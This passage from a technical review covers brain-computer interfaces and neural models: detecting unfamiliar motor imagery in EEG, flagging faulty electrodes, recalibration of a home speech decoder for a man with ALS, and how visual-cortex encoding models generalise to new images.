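- BNCI2014 has nine people who imagined moving the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue.
- Schirrmeister2017 has 12 people who actually moved their fingers or toes, or rested.
- Stieger2021 has 62 people, trained beforehand, who imagined moving the left hand, right hand or both, or rested. It has 450 trials per class, at least three times as many as the others.

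The seven detection methods were softmax confidence, the energy score, nearest-neighbour distance, deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, DDU and DUQ. DDU fits a Gaussian to each class's features and flags inputs whose features have low density under those Gaussians. DUQ learns a centre for each class and flags inputs far from all of them. The researchers also tried ReAct, an add-on that caps unusually large activations inside the network, because such activations can make image classifiers overconfident about unfamiliar inputs.

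| Method | Median AUROC, BNCI2014 | Median AUROC, Schirrmeister2017 | Median AUROC, Stieger2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Energy score | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| DDU | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| DUQ | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The 0.74 is for real movements. For imagined movements, the best median was 0.69, among people with prior training. Only Monte Carlo dropout significantly outperformed plain softmax confidence across the datasets. ReAct improved DDU slightly on one dataset but made no significant improvement on the others.

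### Why familiar movements can look unfamiliar

For many users, the network's predictions were less certain for the familiar movements than for the new one. Suppose a tired user only weakly imagines moving the left hand, and the network gives 40% to the left hand, 35% to the right and 25% to the feet. The same user then imagines a tongue movement that resembles the feet pattern, and the network gives 80% to the feet. A detector based on confidence would block the first and pass the second. Noise often makes predictions for familiar movements uncertain in EEG, whereas most photographs in an image benchmark are easy to classify. Methods that model the features directly also have trouble, because noise spreads the familiar trials over a wide region, where unfamiliar ones can also fall.

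Detection also depends on which class was left out of training. In Stieger2021, rest and both-hands imagery were significantly easier to detect than imagery of either hand alone. A developer who tested a detector only on rest would therefore overestimate how well it detects an unfamiliar movement.

### What an AUROC of 0.7 would mean in use

Suppose a user makes 1,000 imagined movements, of which the classifier knows 900, and the device acts on every one that the detector lets through. If the uncertainty scores for known and unfamiliar movements are Gaussian with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.7 puts their means 0.74 standard deviations apart. The errors then depend on the threshold:

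| Threshold | Known movements wrongly blocked (of 900) | Unfamiliar movements wrongly passed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 100 |
| Blocks 5% of known movements | 45 | 82 |
| Blocks 20% of known movements | 180 | 54 |
| Catches 90% of unfamiliar movements | 635 | 10 |

Blocking 5% of movements at random would let through 95 of every 100 unfamiliar ones. At that threshold the detector stops only 13 more than random blocking would, and with an AUROC of 0.6 it would stop only about five more. The detector might not be worth using in a spelling program, where a wrong letter can be fixed with one correction. For a wheelchair near a staircase, the threshold in the last row looks safest, but a chair that doesn't respond to seven commands in ten is barely usable.

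These counts somewhat overstate the harm done by blocking commands, because the classifier would have misread some of them anyway. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) studied a classifier that separates normal from abnormal clinical EEG. When it abstained on the 12% of familiar segments with the highest uncertainty, accuracy on the rest rose from 80.5% to 83.8%. Those figures imply that about 44% of the rejected segments would have been misclassified, compared with 19.5% overall. An uncertainty score can therefore be worth using even if it detects unfamiliar inputs poorly.

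### Who gets the protection

Detection was generally better where the classifier did its ordinary task well. For Monte Carlo dropout, the rank correlation between task AUROC and detection AUROC was 0.83 in Stieger2021 and 0.56 in BNCI2014. Part of the reason is that detection depends on unfamiliar trials looking more uncertain than familiar ones. If the classifier is guessing, every trial looks uncertain and the detection AUROC is near 0.5. Even moderate uncertainty makes an unfamiliar trial stand out when the classifier is nearly sure about every familiar one. Mulder and colleagues also suggest that a network which separates the known classes well leaves more room between them for unfamiliar trials.

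A network that performs its task well may still fail to detect a new movement, because nothing forces it to be uncertain about one. In Schirrmeister2017, the average task AUROC was 0.96, but softmax confidence detected the missing class with a median AUROC of only 0.55. For some users, the task AUROC was 0.95 and detection was worse than guessing, and nobody has identified why. The correlation also doesn't prove that improving one person's classifier would improve their detector. Some people may have cleaner signals, and leaving out a confusing class may make both classification and detection easier.

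The people most likely to send a wrong command therefore tend to have the weakest detector. They are not a small group. *A Neurophysiological Stratification Framework for Intermediate Motor Imagery-BCI Users* cites a study of 99 people in which only 20% exceeded 80% accuracy. For untrained users with few electrodes, *Cognitive load gating system in motor imagery BCIs* gives a typical balanced accuracy of 0.55 to 0.65 on two classes, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Patients may do worse than healthy volunteers. According to *Detection of Movement-Related Brain Activity Associated with Hand and Tongue Movements*, detection accuracy in motor imagery is lower for people with spinal cord injuries than for able-bodied people, although studies have found no significant difference after stroke. *Advancements in the application of brain-computer interfaces based on different paradigms*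 lists a small comparison in which six people with ALS showed weaker changes in the mu and beta rhythms than 11 healthy people.

Mulder and colleagues recommend measuring detection separately for each user with the leave-one-class-out test. The test uses data already collected in the calibration session, so it requires more computation but no more of the user's time. For someone whose detector fails the test, a repeated or confirmed command like the one Leinders and colleagues designed may be safer, though slower.

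### Using the signal's history

A detector can also use the moments before the current one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Asynchronous Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces*, first separate rest from activity, then decide whether the activity is a known command. Their score, TempDens, combines the energy score and the distance from familiar features with a third term,

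‖fₜ − 2fₜ₋₁ + fₜ₋₂‖,

where fₜ is the network's feature vector for the latest two-second window. The term is small when features change smoothly, as they should while someone holds one familiar movement in mind.

With left- and right-hand imagery as the known classes, TempDens averaged an AUROC of 0.70 on the nine people in BNCI2014, while softmax confidence and the energy score stayed near 0.50. It averaged 0.86 on a second dataset of four people. Individual scores in BNCI2014 ranged from 0.51 to 0.92, so some users would still get almost no protection. Feature distance alone reached 0.69, so the history added little there. Feature distance did much better than in Mulder and colleagues' tests, but the reason is unclear because the two groups used different networks, numbers of known classes and ways of dividing the recordings. The first stage also mistook rest for activity, or the reverse,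 in about 19% of windows. All of these tests replayed stored recordings.

### Finding a bad electrode

Corrupted electrodes are an easier problem because a faulty channel can be compared with its own history and with dozens of working neighbours. Some faults also change physical properties, such as electrical resistance, that have little to do with what the user is thinking. *Classifying Intracortical Brain-Machine Interface Signal Disruptions Based on System Performance* (Dunlap, Colachis and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults in implanted arrays by how they can be remedied. Some pass within hours, and a technician can repair others, such as a damaged cable. Software can compensate for some permanent faults but not for others, such as an array that has come out of the brain. It can make up for large losses. Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*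 reports that about 870 of the 1,024 electrodes in one man's implant had stopped working, and that Neuralink changed its recording algorithm to compensate.

In *Increasing Robustness of Brain–Computer Interfaces*, Vasko, Aume and colleagues (2022) used control charts to find bad channels in a paralysed man's 96-channel array. At each session they measured every channel's impedance (its resistance to a small alternating current) and recorded a minute of brain signals while he rested. They charted four quantities: the impedance, the voltage range, the highest correlation between any two channels, and the lowest average correlation between one channel and the rest. Two shorted channels carry nearly the same signal, so the highest correlation jumps. A channel that has lost contact with the brain records mostly surrounding noise, so its average correlation falls.

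All four quantities change slowly in a healthy array, so the researchers fitted a curve to each trend and charted deviations from it. When a chart stayed outside its limits for two sessions in a row, they used a statistical outlier test to identify the responsible channel.

Over 387 sessions and about 37,000 channel checks, the method flagged 100 faults, of which 79 matched known damage. Even if the other 21 were all false alarms, that is about one false alarm per 1,800 checks, a far lower rate than that of the detectors of unfamiliar movements. The method missed a short circuit in three of ten sessions. For each of three channels that had lost contact, it missed the fault in three to six of 25 sessions. Vasko and colleagues knew about these faults when they chose the settings, so the method might perform worse on another array.

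### Decoding without the lost channels

The decoder then has to work without the flagged channels. Vasko and colleagues gave the network an input layer that multiplies healthy channels by one and bad channels by zero. The network then retrains on recent data, using its own predictions as labels, and shifts weight to the remaining channels. The researchers tested this by replacing the most informative channels in stored recordings with signals based on real faulty ones.

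With no damage, the decoder matched the cued movement or rest 89.9% of the time, compared with 61.5% for always predicting rest. With 20 channels corrupted, its accuracy stayed above 85% if the bad channels were masked and fell to about chance if they were not. Masking did significantly worse than retraining from scratch only when 30 or more channels were bad, and retraining from scratch took four to ten times as much computation. With 15 bad channels, masking improved accuracy by 23.6 percentage points with self-labelled retraining and 15.2 without it.

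In these tests, the decoder had immediate information about which channels were bad. In real use, the charts need two sessions to identify them, which could take several days, and the network would be retraining on corrupted signals during that time.

*TriRouter* (Zhou, Li and Liu, 2026) extends the idea to scalp EEG by blending three networks according to how many electrodes are missing. On the four movements of BNCI2014, accuracy was 69.6% with all 22 electrodes, 65.0% with six missing and 44.4% with 16 missing, compared with 37.9% for the best competing method with 16 missing. Guessing would score 25%. TriRouter requires the failed electrodes to be identified in advance.

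Control charts like these would miss two healthy electrodes plugged into each other's sockets, because each channel still looks normal and the swap changes none of the four charted quantities. Bomatter and Gouk tested methods for detecting swapped channels on 19-channel clinical EEG. Scores taken from the classifier were close to guessing. They got better results with a generative model that turns random noise into realistic EEG, by running it backwards on each new segment and checking whether the result looked like random noise. This method's AUROC was 0.75 with two channels swapped and 0.94 with all of them shuffled.

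The same method protected the classifier against another recording error. When half the segments had the wrong sampling rate, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 67.5%. Rejecting the segments that the generative model flagged as unfamiliar raised accuracy to 80.7%, while rejecting those with low softmax confidence raised it only to 69.3%.

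## A speech decoder kept working at home for nearly two years

The best evidence that a decoder can keep up with drifting brain signals comes from the home use of a speech decoder by T15, a man with ALS who can no longer speak intelligibly. In 2023 surgeons implanted four 64-electrode arrays in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. From day 281 after the operation, Card and colleagues let his care partners start the system without a researcher present, and he used it on 364 of the next 397 days. Setup took about 20 minutes a day, and T15 could then use the system for up to 19 hours.

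By day 678 he had used the system for more than 3,800 hours and communicated 183,060 sentences, at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with about seven through an expert interpreter. He also controlled a computer cursor with the same implant and kept a full-time job.

### From brain signals to sentences

For each electrode, a computer counts spikes and measures the signal's power in the frequency range where spikes appear. This gives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds. The computer rescales each number using the previous 5 to 20 utterances, so slow changes in baseline activity largely cancel out. A neural network then estimates the probabilities of 39 English phonemes, silence, and a blank that means no new sound. It also learns a separate correction for each day's signals.

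Because T15 makes no intelligible sounds, nobody can mark when each phoneme begins. Training avoids the need for timings by minimising

−log Σ_π Π_t P(π_t | x),

where x is the recording, π is one possible timing of the sentence's phonemes, and π_t is the phoneme or blank at step t. The sum covers every timing that spells out the right sentence. The correct text is therefore enough to train on, so an ordinary conversation can supply training data.

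A simple language model uses the phoneme probabilities and the frequency of short word sequences in English to build likely sentences from a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words. A larger language model then re-ranks the 100 best candidates, as Card and colleagues told reviewers in *Peer Review File* (2026).

### Which sentences the decoder learns from

After each sentence, T15 looks at an on-screen button to rate the text as correct, one word wrong, mostly correct or incorrect. He can correct the text before rating it. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction screen that offers other candidate sentences, replacements for single words, and a keyboard.

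The decoder trains only on prompted sentences, which T15 reads from a screen, and on personal sentences that he has confirmed as correct. These apparently include sentences that he corrects and then rates as correct, since the researchers told him that fixing single mistakes was important.

Recalibration then runs in the background. After five or six new sentences, the system creates a new correction for that day. Each new sentence has a 67% chance of joining the training set, and the system holds back the rest for testing. The network trains on small batches that mix data from the current day and three random earlier days, which should stop it from fitting one day too closely. The system keeps an updated version only if it does better on the held-back sentences.

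T15's confirmation is the main protection against the decoder learning its own mistakes. CORP, the handwriting method that retrains on text corrected by a language model, has no such step. Suppose drift makes a decoder output "p" where the user meant "b". If "I need a bath" came out as "I need a path", a language model would probably restore the "b", and retraining on the corrected text would help. But if "the bath is cold" came out as "the path is cold", which is also plausible, the language model might leave the error in place, and retraining would then strengthen it. Zhang, Sabatini and colleagues (2026) warn in *ALIGN* that once phoneme errors pass a certain level, labels from a language model can become systematically wrong and the errors can compound. The risk is greatest long after the last session with known text.

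If T15's decoder had trained on everything it produced, the labels for 46.7% of his personal sentences would have contained at least one mistake. T15 estimates that he presses the wrong rating button on less than 1% of sentences. Even if every slip marked a wrong sentence as correct, slips would mislabel only about 1.5% of the confirmed sentences. He also had a reason to be careful, because the researchers had told him that false "correct" ratings could make the decoder worse. Nobody can check his ratings independently, since only he knows what he meant to say.

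A drawback of training only on confirmed sentences is that the decoder already gets most of them right or nearly right. Corrected sentences averaged 10.5 words, of which T15 changed 1.3. In answers that Card and colleagues published with the study, T15 says he labels a hopeless sentence incorrect without trying to fix it. He estimates that when he opens the correction screen, he gets the sentence fully right 30% to 40% of the time. About a third of his sentences never received a fully correct label, and those are probably the ones the decoder could learn most from.

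The held-back test sentences have the same bias if they come from the same pool of confirmed sentences. An update could then pass the test while making the decoder less accurate on difficult sentences. Prompted sentences partly address this because their correct text is known however badly the decoder performs. T15 could choose to read up to 20 of them at the start of each day.

### The user as a monitor

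Unlike the cursor monitor MINDFUL, T15's ratings record whether the output matched what the user intended, so they can reveal a change in P(y|x) even when the signals look ordinary.

However, T15 turns the rating feature off three or four times a week, sometimes because his chair is too far from the eye tracker and sometimes because he needs to talk quickly in an emergency. He estimates that this affects less than 1% of his sentences, but a mistake in some of them could matter a great deal.

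While T15 slept, the decoder occasionally falsely detected speech in idle brain activity and produced nonsense. Using eye-tracking data, the researchers classed 3,714 "sentences" as produced while he was tired or asleep and 139,364 as produced while he was alert. Because he normally rated sentences with his eyes, nonsense produced during sleep went unrated and so stayed out of the training data.

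### Why test accuracy and daily accuracy differ so much

On prompted sentences, the newest decoder got 99.2% of words right. In daily life, 53.3% of sentences were fully correct without edits, 12.9% were correct after T15 fixed them, 26.1% were mostly correct, and 7.7% were incorrect. Much of the apparent drop arises because the first figure counts words and the others count whole sentences. A sentence of n words is wholly correct with probability pⁿ if each word is independently right with probability p.

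T15's 183,060 sentences contained 1,960,163 words, an average of 10.7.

| Test condition | Words correct (%) | 10.7-word sentence wholly correct (%) | 20-word sentence wholly correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempting to speak aloud | 99.2 | 92 | 85 |
| Mouthing silently | 96.5 | 68 | 49 |

The second row is the fairer comparison, because T15 moved to silent speech in daily use. He found it less tiring, and in tests it was faster, at about 50 words a minute instead of 31. The researchers suggest that speaking aloud may produce clearer brain signals because it takes more effort.

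Sentence length and silent speech would therefore reduce the expected share of fully correct sentences to about 68%, which leaves 15 percentage points to explain. That gap may be slightly larger, because sentence lengths vary and short sentences are more likely to be error-free. If the lengths followed a geometric distribution with the same average, the expected share would be 72%.

Errors also aren't independent. T15's longest correctly decoded utterance had 215 words. If errors were independent, a decoder with 96.5% accuracy would have about a 1 in 2,100 chance of getting every word right. He reports that sentences of three words or fewer do badly because the language model has so little context.

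A rough estimate of his everyday word accuracy, based on his corrections and ratings, is 92%. He changed 12.7% of the words in the sentences he corrected, and says that most longer sentences he rates as mostly correct have 85% to 95% of their words right. The estimate assumes that incorrect sentences have half their words wrong and that sentence lengths are similar across the ratings.

Drift may explain part of the difference between 96.5% and 92%, but other factors may also contribute. Accuracy varied with tiredness, speaking speed and topic, and most of the study used an older decoder, which the researchers replaced around day 600. Conversation also differs from prompted sentences, which is itself a distribution shift, and the published figures don't separate its effect from that of changes in the brain signals. The share of fully correct sentences rose in later months, so drift was not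 outpacing the improvements to the system.

### What recalibration contributes

T15's results come from a system that combined many electrodes, a large training set and constant recalibration, so they do not show how much recalibration contributed by itself. After Card and colleagues fixed a serious bug in the background recalibration code on day 412, accuracy in daily use rose immediately. This suggests that recalibration helped, but they do not report the size of the increase.

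His signals were also fairly stable. For each electrode, the researchers measured how much activity changed between rest and speech, then compared the pattern across electrodes from day to day. On three of the four arrays, the average cosine similarity (1 means the same pattern) stayed above 0.6 even between days more than 18 months apart. This measure shows which electrodes respond to speech but not which phonemes they respond to, so a decoder could still need retraining even if the pattern looks the same.

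Testing a decoder on days left out of its training data provides stronger evidence. *Decoding the decoder* (Olak, Boccato and Ferrante, 2026) used recordings from another participant with ALS, who attempted about 12,100 prompted sentences over 24 days. The decoder has a network shared across days and a transformation specific to each day. Removing the daily transformation and retraining raised the phoneme error rate by 3.6 percentage points and the word error rate by 4.4.

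Olak and colleagues then decoded days 22 to 24 using the transformation from day 21. When the shared network had trained on all 24 days, the outdated transformation raised error rates by at most about 2 points. When the network had trained only on days 1 to 21, the increase started at about 6 points and grew to between 10 and 13, even after subtracting the general disadvantage of training on fewer days. Most of the increase therefore comes from the shared network never having seen signals from the new days, so adjusting a small daily correction is unlikely to be enough. The test covers only three days from one person.

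Another approach is to train a decoder to ignore differences between days. Zhang and colleagues add a second classifier that predicts from the network's internal features whether a recording comes from an earlier or a later session. The network learns to decode phonemes while making this classifier fail, which pushes it towards features that stay the same across sessions. Training uses the later recordings without their text. On data from T15 and another participant, the method had lower phoneme and word error rates on unseen sessions than the decoders it was built on.

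Decoders may need little recalibration with some types of brain signal. Ouyang, Walmsley and colleagues (2026, *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS*) followed a man with ALS for 25 months, using electrodes on the surface of his brain. Each electrode records the combined activity of many neurons, so losing a few should matter less. The man repeated 12 syllables aloud, and the researchers later tested fixed decoders on the recordings. A decoder trained on the first six months averaged 55.7% accuracy on later data (guessing would score 8.3%) and lost about 11 percentage points over the 554-day test period. A decoder trained on months 7 to 11 averaged 65.9% on later data, with no significant decline.

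The signals had changed considerably in the first six months after surgery, so the timing of the training data mattered as well as the amount. However, the decoder only had to choose among 12 syllables, which is far easier than decoding conversation, and the man could still speak, though with difficulty.

Background recalibration covered only speech, and T15 recalibrated his cursor himself every day. This took an average of 16.9 minutes with a linear decoder. From day 654 he used a neural network trained on up to 44 earlier sessions, which cut the time to 9.2 minutes. Calibration left the network's weights fixed and only updated the usual signal levels and trained a separate decoder for clicks. Training on many varied days seems to have partly replaced recalibration.

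### Pretraining models of the brain's response to stimulation

Data from earlier sessions can also help when a new session provides very little. The controller in a brain-stimulation device needs a model of how the brain will respond, and collecting data for that model takes up time with the patient. *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining* (Bryan, Muir and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 sessions in two macaques. Researchers used pulses of light to activate neurons that had been genetically altered to respond to light. The model used 20 milliseconds of brain activity recorded before a pulse to forecast the activity that would follow.

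Bryan and colleagues pretrained a shared model on 20 sessions and adapted it to the other 20, repeating this with 20 random divisions. They pretrained it with meta-learning, which adapts the model to a small sample from a session, tests it on other trials from that session, and adjusts the shared parameters so that the next adaptation works better. The final test used trials from the end of each new session, typically about an hour after calibration.

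| Result | 1,000 calibration trials, new session only | 1,000 calibration trials, pretrained | 5,000 calibration trials, new session only | 5,000 calibration trials, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average R² | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Sessions with R² below 0.05 | 16 of 40 | 1 of 40 | not given | not given |

With 1,000 trials, which take just over three minutes to record, pretraining nearly eliminated sessions in which the forecasts were almost useless. It helped most in noisy sessions. With 5,000 trials, or about 17 minutes of stimulation, the remaining difference in average R² was not statistically significant.

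Underspecification is worse when calibration data are scarce. Pretraining probably helps by favouring models that resemble earlier sessions. This can make results worse if the new session is unusual, which may be why 8 of the 40 sessions did better without pretraining at 1,000 trials. Since training is quick, Bryan and colleagues suggest training one model with pretraining and one without, then choosing whichever does better on held-out data.

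A model pretrained on one monkey also worked about as well on the other. But all 40 sessions used the same kind of stimulation in awake animals watching cartoons, so the results give little evidence of how the model would perform during a seizure or with a new type of stimulation. The tests measured forecasts from stored recordings, and no controller used those forecasts to stimulate an animal.

### What the home study depended on

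These results come from one participant, T15, and might not hold for someone whose signals drift faster. He also depended on a research team that kept improving the software and retrained the decoder on all his past data. Each retraining took 24 to 36 hours with the newer model.

He could see the text, judge it and reject it. He usually rates sentences with eye movements, which ALS can eventually impair. He can already operate the whole interface with the brain-controlled cursor instead, but the cursor decoder also drifts, so he would be using one drifting decoder to check another. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* notes more generally that confirmed labels are only as accurate as the user's checking, and that each update takes time and effort.

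Users also need to check the text because a language model can turn badly decoded phonemes into a fluent sentence that the person never meant. T15 rated the decoded sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" mostly correct, but a listener could not tell which words were wrong. The system can read sentences aloud in a synthetic version of his pre-ALS voice, which may make a mistake more convincing. From day 361, the language model also used recent sentences as context, so an uncorrected error could affect the next sentence.

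*From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between fluency and faithfulness to the neural evidence. Using language models to help choose the words can also make it unclear "who said what" (He, Siok and Wang, 2026, *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*).

Comparing the phonemes from the neural network with those in the final sentence provides a check that doesn't need the user. A large difference means that the language model has overridden much of the neural evidence. Card and colleagues used this difference as a substitute for accuracy when they studied the effects of tiredness. The check would still miss an error if the network decoded the wrong phonemes and they happened to form a plausible sentence.

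## Models of the visual cortex tested on unfamiliar images

Researchers can check an encoding model, which predicts neural activity from what an animal sees, only by comparing its predictions with recorded responses, whereas T15 can reject a decoded sentence because he knows what he meant to say. Yet they often build encoding models to avoid recording. With a model like the one in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, they can still simulate experiments on a mouse after destroying its brain tissue to map the wiring. These simulations are most useful for images the mouse never saw, but there are no recordings to check the predictions for those images.

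### Fitting and scoring an encoding model

The usual method starts with a network that has already learned to recognise objects in photographs. The researcher feeds each image x into it and takes the activations of a late layer as a feature vector φ(x). Ridge regression then finds a set of weights w for each neuron by minimising

Σ (yᵢ − w·φ(xᵢ))² + λ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is the neuron's average response to image i. The second term keeps the weights small, which reduces the fitting of noise. The network itself stays fixed.

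A model's score is the correlation r between predicted and recorded responses to images left out of the fitting. Even a perfect model can't reach 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same image. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling from how well a neuron's responses agree across repeats, and often divide the score by it. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) fitted features from 162 networks to neurons in two monkeys, whose median noise ceilings were 0.71 and 0.83. It used the conventional test, dividing one collection of 22,248 object images into five parts and predicting the responses to each part from a fit to the other four.

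A random split of this kind flatters the model because the test images have the same mix of subjects, colours and lighting as the training images. Ridge regression shows how an error can stay hidden. If the features are uncorrelated and the responses have no noise, the fitted weight on one feature is

w_fitted = w_true × S/(S + λ),

where S is the sum of the feature's squared deviations from its mean over the training images. A feature that varies a lot, with S = 10λ, keeps 91% of its true weight. One that hardly varies, with S = λ/10, keeps 9%. Suppose a feature measures how vivid the colours are, and nearly all the training images are muted. The fitted model will almost ignore vividness. A random test set is muted too, so the score stays high, and only a set of vivid images would reveal the mistake.

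### Sorting photographs by colour and contrast

Madan, Xiao and colleagues ran the first large test of visual cortex models on images that differ systematically from the training images (*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, 2024). They knew of only one earlier study of this kind, Ren and Bashivan's *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (2024), which examined responses to synthetic images.

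The recordings come from seven monkeys with electrodes mainly in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to objects. Over 109 sessions, the monkeys saw 8,233 different photographs from more than 300 categories, for 83 milliseconds at a time. The dataset contains over 300,000 responses.

For each session, the researchers ranked the photographs by five properties: contrast, hue, saturation, intensity and colour temperature. They split the photographs in three ways for each property, which made 15 splits per session. With contrast, for example, one model trained on the lower three-quarters and was tested on the top quarter, and another trained on the upper three-quarters and was tested on the bottom quarter. A third model trained on the photographs on either side of a middle band and was tested on that band. For comparison, the researchers also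 held out a random quarter.

Performance was the squared correlation divided by the squared noise ceiling, and the ratios given here are out-of-distribution performance divided by in-distribution performance. All eight networks did worse on the top and bottom quarters. When the top quarter was held out, the best ratio was 0.66, for CLIP (a network trained on images with captions) on photographs with high colour temperature. The worst was 0.20, for a vision transformer on highly saturated photographs. Taking features from an earlier layer did not remove the drop.

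Because the measure is squared, a ratio of 0.20 means that the correlation fell to about 45% of its usual value. Some of the fall may come from the test sets. Suppose the predictable part of a neuron's response has a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, so a perfect model has an r² of 0.8. If the neuron's responses to vivid photographs are more alike, with a predictable variance of only 1, a perfect model's r² drops to 0.5. A separate noise ceiling for each test set would correct for this, but Madan and colleagues appear to have used one ceiling per neuron. The lower variance is unlikely to explain the worst results by itself, since the predictable variance in this example would have to fall 21-fold to produce a ratio of 0.20.

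The team sorted existing photographs and did not alter them, although the account in Harvard SEAS's *Evaluating how brains generalize* could give the impression that they did. The vivid photographs may therefore also show different things, such as toys and fruit, but this change of subject probably isn't the main cause of the model's drop in performance. In a shorter paper on an earlier version of the data, *DNN-based encoding models for the visual cortex fail to generalize* (2024), the same group held out whole categories of object, and the model kept 84% of its performance. It kept 46% on photographs with high hue values, 44% on those with high contrast and 20% on those with high intensity. Holding out categories may be a mild test, however, because the training photographs may still include similar objects, such as spoons when forks are held out.

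The photographs were ordinary and probably similar to those the networks had originally learned from, so the weak point is more likely to be the weights fitted to the neurons than the networks' features. Retraining the networks on neural data might have helped, but Madan and colleagues did not do this.

The ordinary score is also a poor basis for choosing a network. In the published version, Madan and colleagues add that the networks' ranking changed drastically from one distribution shift to another.

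### Later tests with films

In the most similar later tests, people watch films during functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. *VIBE* (2025) describes a model trained on six seasons of the sitcom *Friends* and several films to predict activity in 1,000 brain regions. The average correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.32 for the seventh season and 0.21 for unfamiliar films. The ratio of the squared correlations is 0.43, in the middle of the range for the monkeys. This supports the general finding but isn't a replication, because the species, measurements and type of shift are all different.

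*Probing Multimodal Fusion in the Brain* (2025) also found that the relative performance of a linear model and an attention-based one differed between familiar and unfamiliar films, much as the rankings changed in monkeys. Some networks may be better starting points than others. *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* (Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 image networks and found that those more robust to texture changes better matched activity in early visual areas.

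### A mouse model that worked on new kinds of image

The foundation model of the mouse visual cortex is the best evidence that an encoding model can work well outside its training data. It learns its visual features from neural recordings instead of borrowing them from an image classifier, and has four parts:

- The perspective module uses eye tracking to calculate what part of the screen falls on each part of the retina.
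- The modulation module turns running speed and pupil size into an estimate of the mouse's state of arousal.
- The core combines both with the recent video frames and produces 512 features for each location in the image.
- The readout gives each neuron a location and a set of 512 weights.

If h is the core's feature vector at a neuron's location, the predicted response is

exp(w·h + b),

where w is the neuron's weights and b a constant. The researchers first trained all four parts together on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching natural video, covering about 66,000 neurons. To fit a new mouse, they froze the core and trained only the other three parts, on 4 to 76 minutes of that mouse's responses to natural video. For comparison, they trained separate models from scratch on each new mouse.

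The researchers then tested the models on six types of stimulus. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by an estimate of the highest correlation that the neuron's variability allows. The article plots this score for all six types but gives numbers in the text for only two. For two others, a further experiment compared real neurons' tuning with the model's predictions.

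| Stimulus | Result in new mice |
|---|---|
| Natural video (the training type) | Median score above 0.65 in every mouse with less than 30 minutes of training data |
| Drifting Gabors (patches of moving stripes) | Median score above 0.55 with 16 minutes |
| Noise moving in one direction | Preferred orientation within a median of 4° for the 11% of neurons with the strongest predicted tuning, and 7° for the top 43% |
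| Flashing dots | Preferred location within a median of about 2° of the visual field for strongly tuned neurons |
| Moving random dots | More accurate than models trained from scratch; plotted only |
| Static natural images | More accurate than models trained from scratch; plotted only |

The researchers trained every part of the model only on natural video and chose its settings using other mice. The tuning results are especially strong evidence because they concern individual neurons and use measurements that physiologists have relied on for decades. However, they leave out many neurons, because the researchers used the model's predictions to select the strongly tuned ones, and most neurons showed no strong spatial tuning to the dots.

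In another mouse, whose brain was later mapped under an electron microscope, the model's readout weights alone also predicted which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to, although the model was never given this information. Balanced accuracy was 68%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Models trained from scratch could also predict responses to the moving stripes, but they needed more than an hour of data from the mouse to match what the shared core achieved with 16 minutes. Pooling data across mice therefore greatly reduced the data needed for generalisation, but wasn't necessary for it. The models trained from scratch had the same design and also learned from natural video, so one of those may matter most for generalisation.

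### Do the monkey and mouse results conflict?

The two results sound contradictory, but part of the difference is in how the researchers report them. The monkey study gives the share of performance a model keeps, while the mouse study gives the accuracy it reaches. Suppose a mouse model scores 0.70 on natural video and 0.55 on moving stripes. Squaring the scores, as the monkey study does, gives a ratio of

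0.55²/0.70² ≈ 0.62.

That would be near the top of the range that Madan and colleagues describe as poor generalisation. The text gives only lower bounds for both mouse scores, so the true ratio can't be calculated from it. Still, a model can be useful on new stimuli even if it has lost a good deal of accuracy.

The models also differ in how much neural data they learned from. Each monkey model learned from a single session, with an average of about 2,750 responses per session. The mouse core learned from 15 hours of responses to video before it was fitted to a new animal. The brain areas differ too. Mouse visual cortex responds largely to edges and motion, which are common in natural video, whereas neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex respond to more complex combinations of features.

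The size of the shift is harder to compare. Natural video contains edges at every orientation, moving in every direction and at many levels of contrast. Moving stripes combine these features in an unusual way without going far beyond the range of any of them. They may therefore have been the easier test, even though to a person they look much less like natural video than a vivid photograph looks like a muted one. Splitting photographs by saturation removes one end of a range, which forces the fitted weights to extrapolate. If that explains the difference in results, the mouse model should also fail when its training video contains no high-contrast clips. Testing this would be more informative than another comparison between species.

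### More recordings or larger models

A larger network won't help if the problem is missing data. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 million to 300 million parameters on recordings of over 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. The models could predict responses to video, forecast neural activity from earlier activity, and estimate the mouse's behaviour. The scores below are correlations with single responses, not corrected for noise.

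| Model size (parameters) | Recording sessions | Forecast from past activity | Forecast from past activity and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 1 million | 323 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 5 million | 323 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 20 million | 323 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 80 million | 323 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 300 million | 323 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

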